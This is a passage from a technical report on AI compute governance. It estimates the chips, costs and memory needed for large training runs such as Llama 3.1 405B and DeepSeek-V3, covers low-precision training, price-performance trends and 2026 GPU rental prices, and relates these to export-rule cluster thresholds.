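| GB300 | 2,500 | 4,900 | 5,000 | 2,400 | 15,000 | 800 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 3,100 | 17,500 | 700 | 35,000 | 350 |

The 16-bit column is the most reliable, because the others are correct only if a developer can keep 40% utilisation in the shorter formats, but it also depends on the assumed utilisation. At the 35% that Meta achieved with downtime included, the H100 figure rises to about 14,100 chips. Over the 20% to 60% range that Erben and colleagues consider usual, it falls from 24,700 to 8,200. Memory sets a separate minimum, which is not part of the calculation. Nvidia's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025) requires at least 576 80-gigabyte chips to run this model at full size.

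Rubin's provisional speeds come from Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet. A later Nvidia product page lists the same computing speeds but a lower memory bandwidth, 19.2 terabytes per second instead of 22. That would leave the chip counts in the table unchanged, but slower memory could reduce the utilisation a real run achieves.

Nvidia also projects that Rubin will train mixture-of-experts models with a quarter as many chips as the GB200. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin's 4-bit training speed is only 3.5 times Blackwell's, so Nvidia must also be assuming better utilisation. For a developer who stays with 16-bit numbers, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell.

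### What DeepSeek's 8-bit method involves

Lower-precision formats reduce the number of chips needed only if the model still learns properly. An 8-bit number covers a much narrower range than a 16-bit one, so training software multiplies each group of numbers by a scale factor to fit them into the range. If one number in a group is unusually large, scaling it to fit also shrinks the others, which then lose much of their precision.

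DeepSeek limited the errors from 8-bit arithmetic by using a separate scale factor for each group of 128 consecutive intermediate results and each 128-by-128 block of parameters. The chip also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 terms. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 terms.

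DeepSeek ran only the large matrix multiplications in 8 bits. It used 16 or 32 bits for the first and last stages of the model, the attention calculations (which relate tokens to one another), and the step that chooses which experts to use. It also kept a more precise master copy of the parameters, because each update is too small to change an 8-bit number.

Before the main run, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, on about a trillion tokens each. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives their sizes as 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts, differed by less than 0.25% between the two formats, which DeepSeek considers within the normal variation between runs. DeepSeek did not train the full model in both formats, so any reduction in accuracy at full scale has to be estimated by a fairly short extrapolation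 from these trials.

### How well 4-bit training works

Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, allows only eight magnitudes for a number: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor. For *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens twice, once mainly in 4-bit numbers and once in 8-bit.

The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run, then ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did a little better in mathematics but worse in coding, where it averaged 56.7% against 59.5%. Nvidia suspects the coding gap is noise in the tests. The comparison doesn't show how much either model lost relative to 16-bit training.

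Getting this close took several precautions. Nvidia kept 16% of the linear layers, where most of the multiplication happens, in 16-bit numbers because training broke down when all of them used 4 bits. It also kept the attention calculations and the master copy of the parameters in higher-precision formats. It spread out unusually large values, and rounded some numbers up or down at random so that the rounding errors would tend to cancel. When Nvidia removed any one of these techniques, the model learned less well. But training stayed stable with fewer layers in 16-bit, so 16% was probably more than necessary.

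*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger test, an Nvidia model with 55 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens mainly in 4-bit numbers. Training took 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice as much as DeepSeek-V3 and about a sixth as much as Llama 3.1 405B. At three points in the run, Nvidia copied the model and continued training the copy in 16-bit for 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the copies' loss. Training became unstable late in the run, but a 16-bit copy had the same problem, so the 4-bit format was probably not the main cause.

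Testing these copies takes less compute than a full comparison, but a model trained in 16-bit from the start might have ended up further ahead. Nvidia's earlier work suggests that small differences in loss have little effect on ability. With *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a smaller model in the same family, switching to 8-bit for the last stretch of training lowered the loss but brought no sustained improvement on any test.

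All three results come from the company that sells the chips, although it has published Ultra's training recipe and parameters. The results are strong evidence that 4-bit training is practical for large models, but assuming it also works at the scale of the Llama run means extrapolating by a factor of about six.

### How much time the shorter formats save

Nvidia's 2025 paper covers accuracy but doesn't measure how much faster the whole run became. The sensitive layers that stay in 16-bit limit the gain. If 15% of the multiplication stays in 16-bit and the rest runs six times as fast, as the GB300's peak speeds allow, the run takes 0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 6, or 29%, of the original time. That makes it 3.4 times as fast instead of six, so the Llama run would need about 1,400 GB300s instead of 800. On Rubin, the same calculation gives about 750 chips instead of 350. Nvidia's paper also allows the sensitive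 layers to run in 8-bit, which would reduce the number of GB300s to about 1,100.

Even these estimates are optimistic, because they ignore the work outside the linear layers. *Quartet II* (2026) tested a 4-bit method on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, using a single consumer graphics card, the RTX 5090. Training ran 1.85 times as fast as in 16-bit, and operations that the method doesn't speed up took about 60% of the remaining time. That share should fall considerably in larger models, which spend more of their time on multiplication.

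*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports an even smaller gain. A model with 4 billion parameters trained only about 20% faster with Nvidia's 4-bit method than in 16-bit. The developers switched back to 16-bit for the last quarter of the 6 trillion training tokens, which reduces the gain over the whole run to roughly 14% if the time per token depends only on the precision.

If the Llama run gained only 20% from 4-bit numbers, it would need about 4,100 GB300s. A plausible range is therefore 1,100 to 4,100, and large models are likely to gain more than the small ones in these tests. A rule that must not miss such a run should be designed for the low end. An inspector who wants to show that a particular cluster could have completed the run has to use the high end or find out how the developer trained the model.

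### Common errors

The H100's listed speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second both for 16-bit work with sparsity and for 8-bit work without it, so the number alone doesn't show which is meant. Using it for ordinary 16-bit training halves the estimate for the Llama run, from 12,400 chips to 6,200. The same mistake is possible with Rubin, which has two listed 4-bit speeds. A footnote in the datasheet explains that the higher one, which Nvidia quotes for inference, is a speed with sparsity. An inspector who used it would underestimate the number of chips by 30%.

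Assuming chips run at peak speed causes a larger error. It would put the Llama run at 27 days on Meta's cluster, about a third of the 78 days that the reported hours imply. Tuning can't fully close this gap. *Deep Ignorance* cites 794.5 trillion FLOP/s as the most an H100 can reach in practice on matrix multiplication alone, about 80% of its official peak. *LLMQ* (2025) found a similar shortfall on the L40S, another Nvidia chip, but measured slightly more than the official peak on two consumer cards. Starting from the speed a comparable run achieved is therefore safer.

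Press reports sometimes misattribute training figures. Notebookcheck gave 39.3 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, but that is Meta's total for three models of different sizes. Calculating utilisation from it gives 27% instead of 35%. The same article put the training data at 16.55 trillion tokens, which is the amount Meta's scaling laws recommended. The actual run used 15.6 trillion.

The last common error is to treat the final run as the whole project. DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours, and the much-quoted $5.6 million cost based on them, exclude its earlier research and experiments. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a model, including experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run (90% range). This estimate is based on evidence about a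 few older models and Meta's infrastructure, so it may not fit current developers well.

Planned trial runs need not add much compute, although failed large runs use far more. Meta trained each of the small models it used to derive its scaling laws with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, so even a hundred models at the upper end would have added less than 3% to the compute for the Llama run.

This extra work doesn't require a larger cluster than the final run, so it needn't push a developer over a cluster threshold. If DeepSeek had done all of it on the same 2,048 chips, the multiplier from Cottier and colleagues would imply 68 to 227 days of use instead of 57, which would give inspectors more time to notice the cluster. A developer could also spread the work over several small clusters, since most experiments don't need to share results while they run. A developer who copies a published method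 may need little computing beyond the final run.

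## Measuring and projecting what a dollar of hardware buys

The widely quoted $5.6 million for DeepSeek's training run is the cost of renting chips for 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 each. Buying the 2,048 chips, with servers and a network, would have cost about $116 million at 2024 H100 prices. Both figures are correct because they measure different things, the cost of a run and the cost of a cluster. Any claim about price-performance depends on choices like this, and some of them change the answer by a factor of two or more.

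### The choices behind a price-performance figure

Advertised prices can differ a lot from what buyers pay. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two measures use different data, so the 29% gap isn't purely a discount.

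The purchase price is the measure to use for who can afford to own a cluster, and the rent for who can afford a single run. For developers who own their chips, Cottier and colleagues instead measure the value the hardware loses during the run, assuming it loses about 28% a year as better chips appear. Applied to DeepSeek's run, their method gives about $5.8 million before electricity, close to the rent. That agreement is partly luck, since they found that cloud prices gave costs about twice as high as this method on average. They estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy, but that the final run cost only $40 million, including electricity.

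A chip also needs a server and a network. Cottier and colleagues compared the prices of three generations of Nvidia servers with the prices of the chips inside, and found that the server multiplied the cost by 1.64 on average. In Nvidia's reference design for H100 clusters, the network between servers accounts for about 19% of the total cost, which multiplies the cost again by 1.23. With both included, the total is about twice the price of the chips alone.

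Recent asking prices support the first factor. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* puts a new eight-chip H100 server at $324,438, or $40,555 per chip. That is 1.56 times the 2025 price of a single H100, $26,000.

Most series measure performance by peak speed because manufacturers publish it. Peak speed overstates what a buyer gets, but this doesn't change the trend if utilisation stays about the same from one generation to the next. The choice of number format matters more, because new chips have improved fastest in the formats with the fewest bits. Adjusting for inflation has a smaller effect. It raises the prices of old chips relative to new ones, so the measured improvement is a little faster.

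### Epoch's series for 2023 to 2025

The most complete recent series comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. It covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, Epoch divides the combined TPP of all the chips sold by the money spent on them:

**performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units) ÷ sum of (price × units)**

The more buyers spend on a chip, the more it affects the average. The table adds up Epoch's figures for individual chips. An H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, and the Blackwell share is the share of spending that went to the GB200 and GB300.

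| Quarter | Spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Blackwell share | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 3.8 | – | 0.92 |
| 2023 Q2 | 7.7 | – | 0.87 |
| 2023 Q3 | 11.9 | – | 0.87 |
| 2023 Q4 | 15.5 | – | 0.89 |
| 2024 Q1 | 22.4 | – | 0.94 |
| 2024 Q2 | 26.9 | – | 0.98 |
| 2024 Q3 | 32.4 | – | 1.03 |
| 2024 Q4 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q1 | 42.0 | 47% | 1.60 |
| 2025 Q2 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
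| 2025 Q3 | 50.9 | 72% | 2.27 |
| 2025 Q4 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Epoch estimates from these quarters that performance per dollar grew 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At 49%, it doubles every 1.7 years. Without adjusting for inflation, the rate is 45%.

Growth was much less steady than the trend. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to the H100, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The trend therefore depends on a single change of generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year instead of 49%. Epoch's interval reflects the scatter of these twelve points, not uncertainty about when the next generation will arrive or what it will cost.

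Measuring performance in TPP also raises the rate, because TPP is calculated from the GB300's 4-bit speed. On that basis, the GB300 offers 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. For a developer who trains in 16-bit numbers, it offers only about 1.55 times as much, which is less than the GB200's 1.76. Using the 16-bit figure for the GB300, and leaving every other chip unchanged, lowers the fitted trend to about 40% a year. Epoch's version is still the right one for pricing a threshold written in TPP, since it uses the same unit.

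Epoch gives each chip a single price, except for the H100 and H200, whose price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The series omits discounts and surcharges on other chips and ends just before the shortages of 2026.

### Why Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper

On Epoch's scale, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.88 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 offers 4.38 times as much. Much of the difference comes from what Epoch counts in each chip's price. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay partners to manufacture them, so Epoch uses the production cost plus the partner's margin. The price of an H100 also includes Nvidia's margin, which is usually much larger.

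Cottier and colleagues estimated that an H100 costs about $5,300 to manufacture. At that price it would score 4.9, between Amazon's chip and Google's. The comparison is rough because the $5,300 excludes design costs, but it suggests that the three chips differ far less in their technology than in how much a buyer gets per dollar.

Developers other than Google and Amazon can't buy chips at production cost, so estimates of what their clusters cost should use market prices. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to other companies, but Epoch's data doesn't yet include those sales.

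### The longer record

Computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew about 33% a year, across 470 graphics processors (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. For the 26 GPU models that AI researchers typically used, it doubled every 2.07 years, with a 95% interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years.

Epoch's 1.7 years lies inside that interval, so the two results don't establish that progress has sped up. They also measure different things. The older figures count every hardware model equally, regardless of sales, and use 32-bit speed, which leaves out the circuits for shorter formats that now perform most training computation. Epoch's own comparison over a longer period is closer to like for like. After inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the TPP, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective. That is also an improvement of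 about 49% a year over nine years.

Even so, Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs, measured as lost hardware value plus electricity, rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9).

### What happened to rents in 2026

Renting an H100 used to get cheaper every year. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps arrange rentals, records one-year contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. The typical one-year contract then rose from $1.70 that October to $2.35 in March 2026, and providers ran out of chips to rent on demand. Most of the market had expected prices to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

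Reports on the rest of the year agree that rents rose, but give different figures. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using data from the rental broker Ornn, found that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable. Even the A100, a chip from 2020, cost more to rent than at the start of the year. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian article, gives 143%, 111% and 54% for the same three chips and 9% for the A100. These figures probably show how far rents exceeded what steady depreciation over six years would predict, which is how Asianet Newsable describes the range of 9% to 143%.

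A larger disagreement concerns the B200. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports that Silicon Data, which compiles prices from about 100 sources, had it at just under $5 an hour in January and $5.50 to $5.80 in August. That rise of 10% to 20% compares with 120% in Ornn's data. Most of the difference comes from the starting price. The investor Tunguz gives Ornn's B200 price in early March as $2.31. If that was the low point of the first quarter, about 23% below the January level, Ornn's January price was around $3. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that Ornn's price had reached $6.75 by September. On these figures, the two companies' prices were nearly $2 apart in January but only about $1 apart in late summer.

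The most recent comparison over a full year for the B300 comes from Liquid Compute, a startup building an exchange for computing capacity. Its figures appear in *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times.

| Index | Chip | Earlier rent per hour | Later rent per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | H100 | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
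| Ornn | H100 | $2.69 (August 2026) | $3.28 (September 2026) | +22% |
| Ornn | B200 | $2.31 (March 2026) | $6.75 (September 2026) | +192% |
| Silicon Data | B200 | just under $5 (January 2026) | $5.50–5.80 (August 2026) | +10–20% |
| Liquid Compute | B300 | $4.55 (November 2025) | $7.19 (November 2026) | +58% |

Even a single firm's price measures can diverge. SemiAnalysis's contract price rose by almost 40% while its index of spot prices fell slightly, from $2.84 to $2.80. The firm explains that providers rarely change their posted prices, so in a shortage, chips become unavailable before posted prices rise. Contract prices are the better guide for large runs, since most rentals last at least six months.

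In November, B300 rents fell by 7% from their level at the end of October. Liquid Compute's chief executive attributes this to the new US export rules, which left Asian data centres with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese customers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden excess of supply. But rents for the H100, H200 and B200 rose in the week to 28 November, while those for the B300 fell by 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

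That article puts the B300 at $10.85 an hour, compared with $7.19 from Liquid Compute and a median posted price of $9.32 from the research site AIMultiple. Because these prices differ so much, any cost estimate for a training run needs to state the index, the date and the contract length. CF Benchmarks, which designs financial indexes, notes that there is no widely established reference price for renting this capacity. Several providers hope to establish one by launching futures contracts on computing, but Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports doubts about whether computing is standardised enough to trade that way.

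### How new chips can be better value while computing gets dearer

Price-performance compares a new chip with an old one, while rent is the hourly price of using an existing chip and depends on demand. If demand grows faster than factories can deliver new chips, developers who can't get a B300 bid for H100s instead, and the rents of both go up.

AIMultiple's posted prices for November 2026 show both effects. An A100 cost $1.94 an hour, an H100 $3.92 and a B300 $9.32. Per 10,000 TPP, the hourly price was $3.89 for the A100, $2.47 for the H100 and $1.73 for the B300. The newest chip was still the cheapest by this measure, although its rent had risen by more than half in a year on Liquid Compute's index. For 16-bit training, the B300 and the H100 cost about the same per operation. This fits SemiAnalysis's observation that H100s can offer the best value for training, and helps explain why the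 older chip kept its price.

The shortage also raised purchase prices. SemiAnalysis reports that contract prices for two common types of server memory were about four and five times as high in early 2026 as a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned projects, which tightened the rental market further.

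Dell, Lenovo and other suppliers have also been asking customers with signed contracts to pay 25% to 30% more at delivery than they had agreed to, and sometimes 45% more, according to Al Bayan's *ارتفاع كبير في أسعار خوادم الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Omni's *Källor* attributes the 45% figure to the Financial Times. The New Indian Express reports that Nvidia now lists the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, at $16,000, up from about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025. The card's performance per dollar has therefore fallen by almost half.

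*Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026) cites reports by Bloomberg and The Information that Nvidia has told large customers to expect a further price increase of 15% to 17% on servers shipped from early 2027. On a trend of 49% a year, a 17% price rise cancels about five months of progress, and a 45% rise cancels about eleven.

### The DeepSeek-V3 run in 2024 and now

The next table shows what DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours would cost at H100 rental prices. The 2024 prices and the 2026 contract price come from SemiAnalysis, the 2026 on-demand price comes from AIMultiple, and the index of completed rentals comes from an October report in EconoTimes.

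| Type of rental | Rent, late 2024 | Cost of run | Rent, 2026 | Cost of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract | $1.90–2.10 | $5.3–5.9 million | $2.10–2.70 (April) | $5.9–7.5 million |
| On demand | $2.85–3.15 | $7.9–8.8 million | $3.92 (November) | $10.9 million |
| Completed rentals | – | – | $2.74 (October) | $7.6 million |

On one-year contracts, the cost rose by about 20%. The on-demand comparison suggests a rise of about 30%, but it mixes two sources and is less reliable.

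Newer chips only partly offset the increase. A B200 is at most about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used. At AIMultiple's median price of $7.99 an hour and the same utilisation, the run would cost at least $8.8 million on B200s. That is less than it would cost on H100s today, but no less than it would have cost on H100s two years ago. Anyone who assumed in 2024 that renters would get the full benefit of price-performance gains would have expected the run to cost less than half as much by now.

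### The price of a threshold-sized cluster

A cluster of 12 million TPP, the threshold in the 2026 export rule, requires 758 H100s. At $26,000 each, the chips cost $19.7 million. Multiplying by 1.64 for the servers and by 1.23 for the network gives $39.8 million. Applying the same network factor to Hashrate Index's asking price for complete servers gives $38 million.

With current chips, the price is less than half of that. Hashrate Index puts a new server with eight B300s at $544,280, or $68,035 per chip. Each chip has 54,000 TPP, so 223 chips exceed the threshold and cost about $19 million, including the network. Using Epoch's price for the GB300, the total is about $17 million.

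The projection below divides both starting prices by the growth in price-performance. The growth rates are Epoch's central estimate, the two ends of its 90% interval, and no improvement.

| Improvement per year | H100 start, after 5 years | After 10 years | B300 start, after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $40 million | $19 million | $19 million |
| 36% | $8.6 million | $1.8 million | $4.1 million | $0.9 million |
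| 49% | $5.4 million | $0.7 million | $2.6 million | $0.4 million |
| 66% | $3.2 million | $0.3 million | $1.5 million | $0.1 million |

The B300 columns are the better guide to what a buyer will face, because starting from the H100 treats a chip launched in 2022 as the best value available today. That puts the projection almost two years behind the trend.

All these figures are in constant dollars and assume that servers and networks improve as fast as chips. In the extreme case where the $20 million that the H100 cluster needs for servers and networks never fell, the cluster would always cost at least that much, however cheap the chips became. But a B300 server offers about twice as much TPP per dollar as an H100 server, so the gains so far have not been limited to the chip.

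Ten-year figures deserve little confidence because they extend a three-year series to more than three times its length. The five-year range, $1.5 million to $4.1 million, is more useful. At $4.1 million, a cluster at the threshold would be a major investment for a medium-sized company. At $1.5 million, a well-funded university group could buy one, and an inspector would have many more potential owners to watch.

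Renting reduces the money needed much further. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, renting 758 H100s for 90 days costs about $4.5 million, roughly a ninth of the purchase price.

Hardware is also only part of a developer's budget. For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate that research staff, including their compensation in company shares, accounted for 29% to 49% of total development cost. Cheaper chips don't reduce staff costs, but a developer can avoid some of them by copying published methods.

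### What could slow the trend

Memory is the most immediate constraint. The research firm TrendForce expects memory supplies to stay tight through 2027, The New Indian Express reports. If shortages held price-performance flat for two years and the 49% trend then resumed, the B300 cluster would cost $5.7 million after five years instead of $2.6 million. Such a pause would not be unusual, since Epoch's series was nearly flat for its first year and a half.

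Packaging and physical limits could have a longer effect. Manufacturers can print a single piece of silicon only up to a certain size, so Nvidia built Blackwell from two large pieces joined in one package, alongside the high-bandwidth memory. Each piece is only about a quarter faster than an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so much of the improvement came from using more silicon and adding circuits for short number formats. More silicon needs more packaging capacity and memory, which both cost money, and developers can't keep halving the number of bits because 4-bit formats leave little to cut.

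Rubin's price will be a useful test of the 49% trend. A Rubin chip with 140,000 TPP, released about 18 months after the GB300, would stay on the trend if it cost no more than about $54,000. At that price, 16-bit performance per dollar would have improved by only about 16% a year.

Power limits the largest developers more than it limits a cluster near the threshold. SemiAnalysis describes single rental deals of 50 to 100 megawatts or more, whereas 758 H100s draw about one megawatt. A shortage of grid connections would still affect small clusters indirectly, by limiting how many chips come into service and keeping rental prices high.

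Profit margins could push the trend in performance per dollar in either direction. Nvidia can charge more while chips are scarce, as the price increases planned for 2027 suggest. But the H100 sells for far more than it costs to make, so performance per dollar could also improve suddenly. If competition from Google's chips or a fall in demand forced Nvidia to cut the H100's price to twice its manufacturing cost, performance per dollar would rise about 2.4-fold.

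## How memory and interconnect limit the size of a cluster

A cluster of 758 H100s and a cluster of 86 Rubin chips both just exceed 12 million TPP, the threshold in the 2026 export rule. But the H100s have 61 terabytes (TB) of high-bandwidth memory in total, and the Rubin chips have only 25 TB. A developer has to fit the model into that memory and move data between the chips fast enough to keep them busy. With too little memory per chip, a run can need more chips than its FLOP alone would require, and slow links reduce the chips' utilisation.

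### The memory floor

Training takes much more memory than running a finished model, because the chips store several extra numbers for each parameter. After each batch, they calculate a gradient, which shows how to adjust the parameter. Adam, a popular method for making these adjustments, also keeps two running averages per parameter, called the optimiser state. In mixed-precision training, the chips multiply 16-bit numbers but keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameters. *ZeRO* (2019) puts the total at 16 bytes per parameter, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks it down as follows.

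| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| 16-bit parameter | 2 |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 |
| 32-bit copy of the parameter | 4 |
| Adam's two averages, 32 bits each | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

This sets a minimum number of chips:

**minimum chips = 16 bytes × parameters ÷ memory per chip**

At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with a trillion parameters takes 16 TB of memory. That requires 200 chips with 80 gigabytes (GB) each, like the H100, or 56 chips with 288 GB each, like Rubin. Activations, the intermediate results that the chips keep until they have calculated the gradients, need additional memory. *ZeRO* gives the smaller example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The parameters fill only 3 GB in 16-bit numbers, yet standard software couldn't train the model on a chip with 32 GB. At 16 bytes per parameter, training takes 24 GB, which leaves 8 GB for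 activations and working space.

The formula assumes that each of these numbers is stored on only one chip. In simple data-parallel training, every chip keeps a full set. *ZeRO* introduced a way to divide them among the chips, and *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) reports that dividing the gradients and optimiser state cuts memory use by up to a factor of eight without additional communication. The saving stops at eight because each chip still keeps a full copy of the parameters, at 2 bytes each.

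Real training runs use more chips than the minimum needed to hold the model in memory. Excluding activations, training Llama 3.1 405B takes 6.5 TB of memory, or 81 H100s, but Nvidia's benchmarking guide specifies 576. Activations probably explain part of the difference, and Nvidia chose its configuration for speed rather than to minimize the number of chips.

The minimum number of chips for a mixture-of-experts model depends on all its parameters, not just the active ones that determine the FLOP. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 10.7 TB, which requires at least 135 chips with 80 GB of memory each.

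### Lowering the floor

Developers can store some of these numbers in fewer bits or move them out of the AI chip's memory. The next table shows how this changes the floor for a trillion parameters.

| Change | Bytes per parameter on the AI chips | Chips with 80 GB | Chips with 288 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 200 | 56 |
| Adam's averages in 16 bits | 12 | 150 | 42 |
| Adam's averages in 8 bits | 10 | 125 | 35 |
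| 32-bit copy and averages in ordinary memory | 4 | 50 | 14 |
| Gradients in ordinary memory too | 2 | 25 | 7 |

Storing the optimiser's averages in fewer bits shouldn't slow training much, since the chip has less data to read and write at each update. But rounding errors could build up and make the model learn less well. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes two optimisers, Adafactor and SM3, that avoid this problem by storing fewer values.

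Moving data to ordinary memory is called offloading. *Systems for Parallel and Distributed Large-Model Deep Learning Training* (2023) explains how it works with Adam. The AI chip calculates the gradients and sends them to the server's ordinary memory, which holds the 32-bit parameters and the averages. The server's main processor updates the parameters there and sends 16-bit copies back while the AI chip continues working. Later software can also use solid-state drives, which are larger but slower.

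How much offloading slows training depends on how much computing the chips do between updates. In a Rubin rack, the links between the main processors and the AI chips carry 65 TB per second, according to Nvidia. Sending a trillion gradients out and the new parameters back moves 4 TB, which takes less than a tenth of a second. The update would take roughly another second, limited by the speed of the ordinary memory. But with a batch of 4 million tokens, the rack's 72 chips would need more than 200 seconds to calculate the gradients in 16-bit at 40% utilisation, so offloading would slow training only slightly. A large cluster finishes each batch much faster, so the delay would take up a larger share of its time, but it also has plenty of memory and less reason to offload.

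Newer hardware makes offloading easier. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) lists twice as much bandwidth between the main processor and the AI chip as a GB300 rack has, and three times as much ordinary memory. An inspector therefore shouldn't treat the 16-byte floor as proof that a smaller cluster couldn't have trained a model.

### When memory sets the number of chips

A large dense model needs far more chips to train quickly than to fit in memory. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model requires 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Finishing in 90 days at 40% utilisation would take 39,000 H100s. Two hundred H100s could hold the model in memory but would take almost 50 years to train it.

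The gap between the number of chips needed to finish training on time and the memory floor is narrower for mixture-of-experts models, and it shrinks as chips improve. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 17% of the chips' 8-bit peak, pre-training V3 in 90 days takes about 1,230 H800s, nine times the memory floor. With Rubin chips at the same percentage of their peak, it would take about 140, less than four times the floor of 38. The ratio falls because Rubin has 8.8 times the H100's 8-bit speed but only 3.6 times its memory. If speed keeps growing faster than memory, the memory floor could eventually set the minimum cluster size for an older, sparse model.

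Memory also has to be fast enough to supply the chip with numbers to multiply. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that an H100 can perform about 300 multiply-accumulates on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory. To stay fully busy, the chip has to reuse each number many times, which requires matrices of at least about 900 by 900. The same calculation for Rubin gives about 1,400 by 1,400, because computing speed has risen more than memory bandwidth. Dividing a model among more chips gives each one smaller matrices, which can leave a fast chip waiting for its own memory.

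### What the chips send one another

Developers can divide the work of training in four main ways.

In **data parallelism**, several copies of the model each process a different part of the batch. The copies then add up their gradients so that they all make the same adjustment. With *N* copies, each sends and receives about 2 × (*N* − 1) ÷ *N* times the size of the gradients, or nearly twice their size when there are many copies.

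**Tensor parallelism** divides individual matrices among chips. Each chip computes only part of a result, so the chips have to combine their parts before the next calculation can start. They do this at almost every layer, when making predictions and when calculating gradients.

In **pipeline parallelism**, each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next group. The groups exchange little data, but the later ones are idle until the first results arrive. Developers reduce the waiting by cutting the batch into smaller pieces. With *p* groups and *m* pieces, a simple schedule leaves the chips idle for (*p* − 1) ÷ (*p* − 1 + *m*) of the time. That is 47% for eight groups and eight pieces, and 10% for eight groups and 64 pieces.

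**Expert parallelism** puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. For each token, a list of numbers is sent to the chip that holds the chosen expert, and that chip sends the result on.

The amount of data varies greatly by method. The next table uses Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas for a model with 100 blocks of two layers each, a width of 12,288 numbers (four times that between the two layers of a block) and a batch of 4 million tokens. Each row shows the work divided eight ways by a single method.

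| Method | What the chips exchange | Numbers exchanged per batch (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients, once per batch | 1.7 |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results, at almost every layer | 138 |
| Pipeline parallelism | Results at the boundary between groups | 0.7 |
| Expert parallelism | Results on their way to and from experts | 8.5 |

Large runs combine several methods. Tensor parallelism usually runs on chips with the fastest links between them, while data and pipeline parallelism can use the slower network between servers. The expert row assumes that each token goes to only one expert, and models that send each token to several experts transfer more data.

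Slow links reduce utilisation when exchanging gradients takes longer than the computation it can overlap with. Suppose 16,384 H100s train a model with 405 billion parameters as 128 copies of 128 chips each, again with 4 million tokens per batch. Each chip holds 6.3 GB of gradients and has to send about 12.6 GB, which takes a quarter of a second over its network link of 50 GB per second. At the speed Meta achieved, the computation takes 1.5 seconds, so the exchange can finish while the chips compute. With a link ten times slower, the exchange would take 2.5 seconds, and the chips would wait for about a second in every step. Utilisation would fall from 41% to about 24%, and the run would need 1.7 times as many chip-hours.

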